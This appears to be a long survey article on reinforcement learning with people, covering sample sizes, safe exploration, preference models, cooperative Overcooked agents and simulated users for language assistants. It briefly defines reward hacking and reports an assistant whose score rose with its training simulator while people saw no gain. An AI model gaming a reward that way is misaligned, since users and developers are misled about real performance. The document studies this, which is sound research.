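# Learning from real interaction with people: few samples, safe exploration and imperfectly modelled preferences

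## What makes people a hard environment to learn in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. This method has produced programs that play Go better than any human, and engineers now also use it to train systems that work with people, such as chat assistants, wearable robots and health apps. People are much harder to learn from than a board game, and we can see why by describing an ordinary conversation in the field's terms.

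### A conversation as a decision problem

An assistant might help a customer whose parcel has not arrived. The customer describes the problem, and the assistant can ask for the order number, offer a refund or explain how to track the parcel. The customer answers, and after a few turns they settle the matter or the customer gives up.

The assistant is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. The *state* is the information the agent uses to choose, here the conversation so far, and the *action* is its next reply. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that assigns a probability to each possible reply in each state. The *reward* is a number, perhaps 1 if the customer confirms that the problem is solved and 0 otherwise, and the *reward function* is the formula or model that produces it. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total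 reward. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, describe customer conversations in this form, with a reward that arrives only at the end, so the training procedure has to determine which earlier replies contributed to it.

The remaining ingredient is the *transition function*, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. In a conversation, the next state consists of the old transcript, the assistant's reply and the customer's next message, and only that message is uncertain. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) accordingly defines the dynamics of a conversation entirely by the process that generates the human's responses, which makes the user the transition function for the purposes of learning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and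 Andrew Barto's standard textbook, defines the environment as whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily, and this includes the user.

According to the same chapter, the state should include everything about the past that affects the future, a condition that conversations seldom meet. A transcript leaves out that the customer is in a hurry, misread the last message, or had a bad experience with a different assistant last week. *MIMESIS* (2026), which presents a language model trained to play the user, notes that ordinary chat logs record what users say but generally omit why they say it. Two customers with identical transcripts can therefore react differently to the same reply, and the learner cannot distinguish that difference from noise.

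People are a hard environment to learn in because there is only one of each person, who responds at human speed and remembers what happened. In Go, by contrast, a developer can run thousands of games at once, reset the board after each, and have the agent practise against copies of itself, which is known as *self-play*. Engineers can do something similar with a computer by taking a snapshot of a virtual machine in the middle of a task, forking it, and trying a different command in each copy.

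To find out which of two replies is better at some point in a conversation, the method that Gao and colleagues propose plays the conversation to the end from each reply and compares the final scores. Rewinding the text only requires feeding the partial transcript back into the model. But the second run needs a user who has never seen the first reply, and a real customer cannot forget it. Gao and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the user instead. Such a stand-in is called a *human simulator*, and the difference between how an agent does with simulated people and how it does with real ones is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

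Without a simulator, the developer can only try each reply on a different group of customers and compare the averages. This is slow, because differences between customers make the difference between the replies harder to detect. It also exposes customers to whatever the agent tries. The developer still needs a way to tell which outcome the customers wanted. Few samples, harm during learning and uncertain preferences are the three difficulties that separate learning with people from learning in a game.

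### Few samples

*Sample complexity* is the number of interactions or human judgements that an agent or its developer needs in order to learn something to a given accuracy. Even a very simple question can have a high one. Suppose a developer wants to know whether users prefer a new version of an assistant to the old one, and asks each of n users to compare a reply from each. If the versions are equally good, the new one should win 50% of the time. Suppose that it really wins 55%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of comparisons required is roughly

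n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the cut-offs of the normal distribution for those two requirements, 0.25 is the variance of a single fifty-fifty vote, and d is the distance from 50%. For a true preference of 55%, d is 0.05 and n comes to about 780. For 51% it is about 19,600. Because d enters as a square, an improvement one fifth the size takes 25 times as many comparisons to detect.

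A company with millions of users can collect 19,600 votes in a day, but a clinic fitting a device to a patient or a trial with a few dozen participants cannot. Those votes also settle only one comparison, while a product usually improves through many small changes. Learning in general can take fewer votes. A training procedure can use the same 780 judgements to adjust a whole network, and may improve it before there is enough data to prove the improvement statistically.

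An agent that starts from nothing needs even more human feedback. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), considered an agent that succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts. A human evaluator would watch about 1,000 trials before seeing a success, and the agent would learn nothing from the identical feedback up to then. The group wrote that training agents with people would be ideal but was "presently impractical". It first trained its agents to imitate people, using 610,608 short recorded episodes of them playing together in a virtual room. This obstacle has shrunk since 2020 because a modern assistant starts from a language model that already gives usable answers most of the time.

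Users also volunteer little approval. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% tried the same request again with some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Ordinary use therefore offers a good deal to learn from, but most of it comes as remarks that a person or model has to interpret before they can serve as a reward.

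### Harm during learning

A system that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes. *Safe exploration* means trying unfamiliar actions to learn from them, without causing unacceptable harm.

Exploration does only mild harm in a translation service. Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University (2019) observes in *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that it means showing users worse translations, which commercial providers will not do. They show each user only the output that the system ranks highest. Their logs therefore contain no reactions to the alternatives, and standard methods for learning from logs depend on such reactions, so protecting users conflicts to some extent with learning from them quickly.

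When an agent's mistakes can injure people, it takes many harmless trials to show that the agent is safe. If its true rate of harm per trial is p, the chance that it harms no one in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate after n harmless trials. After 300 such trials, the upper bound is still 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 harmless trials.

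Even an agent with a true harm rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, has about a one-in-four chance of harming somebody in 30,000 trials. After one such event, the developer would need about 47,000 trials in all to support the same claim. The trials must also be independent, because 30,000 sessions with the same 50 users provide much less evidence about everybody else.

In a simulator, 30,000 trials take some computing time and hurt no one, but with people every trial puts someone at risk. If the agent's true rate of serious harm were 1 in 1,000, the full test would harm about 30 people unless the developer stopped it early. Safety bars are higher with real people because live experience can establish that a serious harm is rare only after a great many people have borne the risk. Most of the assurance therefore has to exist before the first live trial, from simulation, hard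 limits on what the agent may do, or a supervisor who can step in.

Continued learning weakens even a good record, because the bound of 3/n applies to one fixed policy. Each update creates a new policy, and the count of harmless trials restarts from zero unless the developer has an independent argument that the update could not have made the new policy more dangerous than the old one.

### Uncertain preferences

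In chess, the rules define what counts as winning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* still warns designers to reward only winning, because an agent rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game. *Reward hacking* is the general term for raising the measured reward without serving its intended purpose. The risk is greater when the purpose is to give people what they want, because nobody can fully specify that, so designers have to infer it from what people choose, say and rate.

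Any such inference needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices. The simplest assumption is that people always pick the best option, but a single slip contradicts it. The *Boltzmann-rational model* allows for slips. It assumes that a person picks better options more often, with random errors that grow rarer as the options differ more in value:

P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / (sum of exp(β × value) over all the options)

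or, in short, P(a) is proportional to exp(β × value of a). The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost never errs. With two options worth 1 and 0, and β = 1, the better option has a probability of e/(e + 1), so the person chooses it 73% of the time. At β = 5 the figure is above 99%. With β = 1, the 55% preference in the earlier calculation corresponds to a difference in value of only about 0.2.

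An agent uses its model of the person in reverse, observing choices and looking for the values that would make them most probable. Anca Dragan, who works on human-robot interaction at Berkeley, says in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Anca Dragan*) that roboticists took utility maximisation from economics, added noise, and got good results on a range of tasks. This approach was not enough for harder tasks, such as helping someone steer a robot arm or a simulated lunar lander, where people's commands stray far from what they are trying to achieve. A mismatch between the assumed model of the person and how the person really chooses is called *misspecification*. It can mislead an agent badly, because errors that follow a pattern do not average out with more data.

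*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is a common way to train chat assistants on people's judgements. People first compare or rate a sample of the system's outputs. Developers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. For pairwise comparisons they often use the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Boltzmann formula with two options. Finally, they train the assistant by reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. This saves a great deal of human effort, because the assistant can try a huge number of replies that no person has to read. Riezler reports that a reward model trained on only 800 user ratings improved a translation system by more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to reference translations. However, the reward model extrapolates from a limited sample, and training can push the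 assistant towards replies unlike any that people judged. Developers can counter this by collecting new judgements on *on-policy data*, meaning data produced by the current version of the agent they are training.

### Whether the learning has to be live

Standard RLHF relies on people but does not let the agent learn in live conversation with them. Jin and colleagues consider this a serious limitation because annotators judge isolated answers to requests that are not their own. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make a similar case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, about the AI model in Cursor's code editor. They argue that the computer a coding model works on is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, and that any model of that person introduces errors that training on real users avoids.

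Others see simulation as the only practical way to get enough trials. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants on simulated users to ask clarifying questions, then brings in people to measure the quality of the results and the burden of answering. Jiang and colleagues take a middle position. They point out that companies commonly deploy a fixed policy for days or weeks, log its conversations with real users, retrain it offline and deploy it again.

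There is less direct evidence than these positions might suggest. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on negotiations in which a language model played the other party. Jin and colleagues trained on old chat logs in which another model had rewritten the assistant's side, and they used simulated users for their reasoning tasks. Of these groups, only Cursor's retrained its model on data from people who were using it at the time.

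Part of the disagreement is about how good simulators can become. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts the "big world" hypothesis, that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately, with the "platonic representation" hypothesis, that deep networks will keep converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. If the second holds for human behaviour, live learning may be a stopgap until simulators improve. Jeen holds that simulators learned from data will only ever be approximately correct, and can be wildly wrong outside that data. This seems especially relevant to people, since an agent that tries something new will provoke reactions that no earlier log contains.

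How much accuracy is enough presumably depends on the task, and general arguments do not settle it. Whether live learning is necessary is still disputed, and experience with cooking-game agents, exoskeletons, a toothbrushing app and commercial assistants provides a more concrete test.

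## Cooking-game agents trained without people and tested with them

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version to test how well AI agents cooperate with people. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. At each step, a cook can move one square, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it.

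The game removes two of the difficulties of learning from people. Mistakes hurt nobody, and the designers have fixed the score, so the agent does not have to work out what its partner wants. Human practice partners are still scarce. In one of Carroll and colleagues' training methods, each agent practised for 5 to 11 million time steps, depending on the kitchen, whereas the researchers recorded about 18,000 time steps of play between people per kitchen. An agent therefore has to do most of its practice with artificial partners, and the research described here is about which ones to use.

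### How self-play produces a poor partner

Self-play works very well in competitive games, but Carroll and colleagues explain why it may not work as well in cooperative ones. In a competitive game, an agent might choose a move that guarantees it 3 points against the opponent's best reply. A mistake by the opponent can then only help the agent, perhaps raising its score to 7. In a cooperative game, the agent might choose a move that scores 8 if its partner responds correctly but only 1 if the partner does something else, so the partner's mistake hurts both players.

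Real partners also differ from the agent in ways that are not mistakes. In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central counter and block each other if they go in opposite directions. Either direction works as long as both cooks choose the same one. Suppose for simplicity that they earn 1 point if their directions match and 0 otherwise. If the partner goes clockwise with probability p, the agent earns p on average by going clockwise and 1 − p by going anticlockwise.

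In self-play the partner is a copy of the agent, so p is also the agent's own probability of going clockwise. A new network starts with p near 0.5. If p happens to start at 0.52, going clockwise earns slightly more reward, so training raises p. The copy then goes clockwise more often too, which increases the reward for going clockwise further. Eventually both cooks always go clockwise and get a perfect score. If p had started at 0.48, both would have ended up always going anticlockwise, also with a perfect score. Researchers call such an arbitrary but self-reinforcing choice a *convention*.

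Once both copies follow the convention, the agent never meets a partner coming the other way, so training no longer improves how it handles one. People have no fixed direction, and Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents repeatedly collide with people in this kitchen until the person gave way. In another kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, the agents had learned to use only the upper of two pots. When a person filled the lower pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the upper one.

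The researchers also tried *population-based training*, in which three agents practised with one another and altered copies of the best agent periodically replaced the worst. This had much the same problems as self-play, presumably because agents that train together can settle on a shared convention.

### Training with a model of a person

Carroll and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that behaved more like a person. They recorded between 12 and 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used *behaviour cloning*, training a model to predict and copy recorded human actions. They split the recordings in half and made two clones, one as a practice partner and the other as a stand-in for a person in tests. The clones were crude and sometimes walked into the other player over and over, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

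The human-aware agent began in self-play and gradually switched to practising with the clone. In most kitchens, agents that practised with a competent clone from the start had tended to let it do all the work. When the researchers paired the finished agents with the test clone, the self-play and population agents struggled to match even a clone used directly as the agent. The human-aware agent did much better than they did.

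The advantage was smaller with real people. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three kinds of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Across all kitchens, its lead was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01). However, the researchers had excluded 41 games, many because the player seemed to be obstructing the agent or testing its limits. When those games were included, the lead over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

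Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap narrowed because people adapt. In the smallest kitchen, for example, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter, and players learned to stay out of its way. This helps an inflexible agent more than a flexible one. The clone cannot adapt, so an agent trained with it cannot learn to make use of a person who does.

They also tested a planning program that searched ahead using a prediction of its partner's next moves. It did well when given the exact model of the test clone. With the practice clone as its model instead, it often got stuck in loops and delivered little or nothing, partly because both players always chose the most probable action. An inaccurate model of people can therefore be useful as a practice partner but a poor basis for detailed predictions.

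### Many artificial partners instead of a human model

The 2019 results suggest that an agent needs at least a rough model of people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues argued in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) that it mainly needs practice with varied partners. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, starts with 32 agents trained separately in self-play. These agents differ only in the random starting values of their networks, but that is enough for them to learn different conventions. The researchers save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end, which gives them a pool of 96 partners ranging from complete beginners to experts.

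A new agent then learns to score as highly as possible with partners drawn from this pool. The partners no longer learn, so only the new agent adapts. In the simplified ring game, if half of the partners always go clockwise and half always go anticlockwise, an agent that always goes the same way earns 0.5 on average. An agent that watches its partner briefly and then follows can earn almost 1. The agent's network has a memory, so it can learn to do this.

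The agent did much better when its training pool included early versions of its partners. Paired with a clone made from human games, the agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game with the early versions in the pool and 4.7 without them. With an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0. An agent that has practised only with experts seems to cope badly with a partner who is still learning.

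Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained against a human clone (p < 0.001). People also preferred it to every alternative. One participant said that some partners seemed to know they had to move around the participant, while others got stuck until the participant moved. People significantly preferred the clone-trained agent to a population-trained agent, although teams with either delivered similar numbers of soups.

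This is good evidence that an agent can work with people in this game without having trained on human data. It is weaker evidence that human data adds nothing, because the competing clone had so little of it. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of that data for the practice clone. At the speed of their human study, each recorded game would have lasted four minutes, for a total of about 100 minutes across all five kitchens, compared with 38 hours of play in the study itself. They describe collecting human data for training as expensive, but most of the human time went into testing. They also used a second human clone as one of the test partners when choosing agents for the study, so development was not entirely free of human data.

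### A person who prefers tomatoes

All the partners in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned by trying to score points, but people may want something else from the game. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a kitchen where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but a mixed soup is worth nothing. Tomato soup takes many more steps, so every partner in the pool learned to make onion soup. Adding more partners of the same kind would probably not help, since each would also learn that making onion soup earns more points.

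A person who dislikes onions might start filling a pot with tomatoes. The agent has never seen anyone do this, so it adds an onion and ruins the soup. When Yu and colleagues paired the Fictitious Co-Play agent with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, the team averaged 15.6 points.

Their remedy, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*, gives some practice partners private goals. It trains agents in pairs, in which one agent tries to score points and the other maximises a hidden reward of the form

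hidden reward = w₁ × (onions picked up) + w₂ × (tomatoes picked up) + …

with further terms for events such as picking up a soup or delivering it. The researchers draw the weights at random from short lists. In the tomato kitchen, picking up an onion could be worth −5, 0 or 5, and picking up a tomato 0, 10 or 20. This produces partners that avoid onions, hoard tomatoes or leave the deliveries to somebody else. The researchers trained 36 such partners and kept 18 that differed strongly in how often each event occurred. They added 18 ordinary point-seeking partners, then trained the final agent with the whole pool. With the scripted tomato partner, the new agent's team averaged 277.9 points.

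Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed way of playing, there is a hidden reward under which a player would have no reason to change it. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since a reward of zero for everything would satisfy it, and it doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner. In practice, the method covers the preferences that designers can express with their list of events, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing the list takes knowledge of the game. The list is itself a rough model of what people might care about, and training produces the behaviour that would follow from those preferences.

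Sixty volunteers tested the agents, 12 in each of five kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, the new agent correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot an average of 1.41 times per game, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent never did. This benefit did not appear in the scores. In one of the two starting positions, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 351.3 points and the new agent 331.6, a small difference relative to the variation between games. The researchers had told people to score as highly as they could in these games, and a person who prefers tomatoes can give in and cook onions. In an earlier round of free play, people ranked the new agent first in every kitchen except Coordination Ring. The scores in the tomato kitchen alone would have given a developer no reason to choose the agent that people liked better.

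The final agent still maximises the game's points. It helps with tomato soup largely because this is the best way to score with somebody who is already cooking it. (In this kitchen the researchers also gave it small bonuses for useful tomato moves, which they halved but did not remove over the course of training.) If a person wanted to play slowly and try things out, even if that lost points, the agent would have no reason to go along with it. That would require a different design, in which the agent treats the person's goal as unknown and tries to infer it.

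### Unfamiliar positions and incompatible habits

Carroll and colleagues had considered another explanation for their results in 2019. Their clone was more erratic than a self-play agent, so practising with it took the learner into a wider range of positions. That variety may have helped the learner, rather than the clone's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, partly because the population-trained agents, which should have been more robust, failed in similar ways. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues tested the idea directly in *OvercookedV2* (2025) and found that it explains much of the problem.

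A simple guessing game illustrates the difference between poor coverage of a game's states and incompatible conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and each button lights one of two bulbs depending on the animal. An odd-numbered bulb always means one animal and an even-numbered bulb the other, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice chooses, without any prior agreement. Agents trained in self-play still fail with new partners, because each Alice settles on one button and her Bob never learns what the other buttons' bulbs mean.

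Gessler and colleagues tested how much of this happens in Overcooked by training ten agents separately in each kitchen. They let every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth position from those games, then had each agent continue in self-play from randomly chosen saved positions. They repeated this ten times during training. Different agents never trained together, so they had no chance to develop a shared convention. The table gives average test scores. The third column shows *cross-play*, in which agents from separate training runs play together.

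| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with own copy | Ordinary self-play, in cross-play | Wider starting positions, in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Training from a wider range of starting positions more than doubled the cross-play score in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and almost removed the problem in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, agents trained this way still scored 71 points more with copies of themselves than with each other. That is the kitchen where the cooks have to agree on a direction, so the remaining difference may well come from conventions.

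Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for measuring coordination with unfamiliar partners. Their finding also weakens the 2019 case for human models, because practising with a clone may have helped partly by putting agents in unusual positions. But these tests paired AI agents only with each other, so they do not show how much of the gain would carry over to people.

The group then designed harder kitchens, also under the name OvercookedV2, in which the cooks see only part of the room and sometimes only one of them can see which recipe to make. In some of these kitchens, that cook can press a button that shows the other the recipe but loses points. Self-play agents avoid the button by inventing a private signal, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the counter. In the simplest kitchen of this kind, they averaged 154 points with their own copies and −55 in cross-play,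 where the score can be negative because a wrong delivery can lose points. Training from a wider range of starting positions raised the cross-play score only to −17, since it does not teach an agent what a stranger's signal means. Fictitious Co-Play reached 46 in cross-play, but scored just 64 with its own copies.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, went back to the original kitchens with a different way to vary the partners. Their method picks a state of the game, such as a cook standing in a particular part of the corridor, and trains a partner with a penalty for coming near it:

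partner's reward = game reward − α / (distance to the blocked state + ε)

where α sets the strength of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partner still has to deliver soup, so it finds a way around. Blocking different states produces partners with different routes and habits. The final agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself, and learns from the ordinary game score.

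Blocking some states makes a partner useless, for example by preventing it from fetching a plate. The method therefore estimates ΔV, the amount by which blocking a state lowers the expected score, and selects states to block with probability proportional to exp(−β × ΔV). This has the same form as the Boltzmann formula for human choice. The parameter β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so selection is uniformly random at first and later tends to avoid the most damaging states.

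In cross-play in Coordination Ring, the state-blocking agents averaged 316 points, compared with 166 for Fictitious Co-Play and 41 for ordinary self-play. In another game, four agents must each reach a different one of four destinations, which they can divide up in 24 equally good ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but only 77 in cross-play, compared with 957 for the state-blocking agents.

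Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, covering seven training methods in five kitchens, without knowing which method had produced their partner. State blocking had the highest average score in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and people rated it highest for teamwork. These results are stronger evidence than cross-play alone that training with varied artificial partners can prepare an agent for people. None of the seven methods used a human clone in training, so the study does not show whether adding one would help further.

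It also leaves the tomato problem unresolved. The kitchens in the study did not offer a choice between two soups, and the selection rule steers training away from partners whose habits lower the score a lot, such as someone who insists on the slower recipe. My reading would be wrong only if state blocking happened to produce such partners anyway, which Kang and colleagues did not test.

### What a one-minute game leaves out

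The later studies make a convincing case that an agent can do without a model learned from human recordings when the task is this small and has a known score. This is partly because each cook has only six possible actions in a room of a few dozen squares, so a modest number of artificial partners can cover much of what a person might do. A customer writing to a chat assistant can say almost anything, and random variation on a self-play partner would mostly produce nonsense. Developers of chat assistants therefore tend to use language models to play the user, so it matters again how closely the model resembles a person.

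The games are also too short to show how a working relationship develops. People learned the agents' habits within minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed during the tests. Over weeks, a person might learn to work around a bad partner or give up on it, and a one-minute score would not show which. Collisions on a screen only slow the game down, but a physical robot that kept pushing until the person gave way would be dangerous.

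Some participants spent their time getting in the agent's way to see what it would do, even though they had agreed to play a game with a stated objective. Carroll and colleagues could leave those games out of their main analysis, but the developer of a public product has to serve such users too.

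## Simulated users for language assistants

The simplest way to simulate a user is to give a language model written instructions to play one, such as a customer with a given name and postcode who wants to return an air purifier and writes short messages. A program then passes messages between this model and the assistant until the simulated user signals that it has finished or the conversation reaches a length limit.

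The other method is to *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further, on recorded conversations. This kind of simulator learns to predict the user's next message, whereas an assistant learns to predict the next reply. This is behaviour cloning again, applied to text instead of a cook's moves. Engineers who simulate a walking body can start from the laws of mechanics, but those who simulate a user have only examples of human writing.

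Simulated users are attractive mostly because they make it practical to train on a large number of conversations. Each training run in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took three days on eight graphics processors. The researchers later tested the results with people, paying each participant $10 for a session of about 40 minutes. At that rate, holding the conversations for just one of the 16 runs with people would cost about $1 million and take about 67,000 hours of their time.

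Simulated users also come to no harm if the assistant gives terrible advice early in training, and their conversations can be restarted. Suh and colleagues used these restarts in training with an algorithm called GRPO, which runs five conversations from the same starting point, compares their scores, and makes the replies in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### People in the customer's role

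A simulator is useful only to the extent that success with it carries over to people. τ-bench (tau-bench), a widely used test of customer-service agents, depends on this assumption. Each task gives the customer, played by a language model, an instruction such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and gives the agent a database and a set of company rules. At the end, a program checks whether the database contains the right changes.

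In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people in the United States, using 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

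The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the models explained themselves more fully. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, ran into an authentication error, and was then unsure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained in full sentences which details it had and which it didn't. The conversation took eight turns with the participant and three with GPT-4o.

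Such differences were common across the study. About 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Roughly half of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite word such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 15% of people's. Simulators tended to give identifying details before the agent asked for them. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain or repeat themselves, while simulators apologised and suggested another approach. An agent that has only interacted with such simulated customers has had little practice at getting information from people or recovering after it has annoyed them.

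Four models in the study were trained specifically to imitate people, and the agent did worse with them than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. One, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

### The User-Sim Index

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. Four of the scores describe how the user behaves. For each feature of behaviour, such as the percentage of polite messages, the researchers compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

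similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The similarity is 100 if the two values are equal. For politeness, GPT-4o's value is 49.0% and the human value is 15.3%, so the similarity is about 48. Each behaviour score is the average similarity over several such features.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty and take the difference between the two rates within each band. They average these differences, giving more weight to bands with more tasks, and subtract the result from 100%. The sixth score compares the ratings that simulators and people give the agent in a survey afterwards. The index is the simple average of all six scores.

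The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, with 76.0. The figure for people, 92.7, measures how closely the three groups of participants agreed with one another.

| Component | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, punctuation, repetition | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | How much detail the user gives, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
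| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions, pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task outcomes | Agent's success at each level of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Survey answers after the conversation | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

About two thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from communication style and ratings. Some of the style gap is probably harmless. In a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used a dash in 59% of its messages and people used one in 1.7% of theirs, but this difference seems unlikely to teach an assistant anything bad. DeepSeek came fairly close to the human figure on task outcomes, which matter more to anyone testing an agent. The scores for reactions to errors are rough, because the method counts words such as "unacceptable" anywhere in the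 conversation without checking whether the agent had made a mistake.

The gap in ratings is more worrying, since developers often use a model's ratings as the reward in training. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. The automatic database check also agreed poorly with people, who considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the check misses much of what matters to users. That seems right, though a customer can also be satisfied because they haven't noticed that the agent changed the wrong booking.

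More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The researchers tried better instructions in one case, asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt about twice as often as people did and showed even less emotion than before, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

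### Training one assistant with four kinds of user

Zhou and colleagues showed that simulators differ from people, but an assistant might still learn something useful from an unrealistic partner, as the cooking agents did. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of the same assistant with different simulators and having people judge the results.

The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Every simulator in the main comparison used the same 14-billion-parameter model, so the differences came from how the researchers had turned it into a user. For the simplest version, they told the model to play a user and gave it a summary of what that user wanted. A second version began each conversation with a real person's opening message from WildChat and generated the rest. A third added a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.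 The fourth also began with a real opening message, but the researchers had fine-tuned the model on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

Each practice conversation ran for up to five exchanges. Two other language models then read the conversation and the summary of the user's goal, which the assistant had not seen, and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average of their scores was the reward.

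Finally, 283 people used the assistants for a writing task, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Each person picked a topic from a list and, for at least five turns, chose the better of two replies shown side by side from anonymous assistants. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons against the untrained one, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player.

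The researchers also ran automatic tests. WildBench consists of 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat conversations, each with a checklist for a good answer. In *cross-simulator* tests, they paired each trained assistant with every simulator, including those not used in its training. The judge scores in the table below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Practice partner | WildBench checklist items met | Judge score with simplest role-player | Judge score with fine-tuned simulator | Wins against untrained assistant, judged by people |
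|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Simplest role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real opening | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | Not tested |
| Role-player with personalities | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the simplest role-player raised the assistant's score with that same role-player by 20 points, but people noticed no improvement. A developer who tested the assistant only with its training partner would have thought the training was a great success. The cross-simulator test was better at revealing the problem. The assistant trained with the role-player scored almost 10 points lower than the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator when that simulator was the user, although the two scored nearly the same when the role-player was the user.

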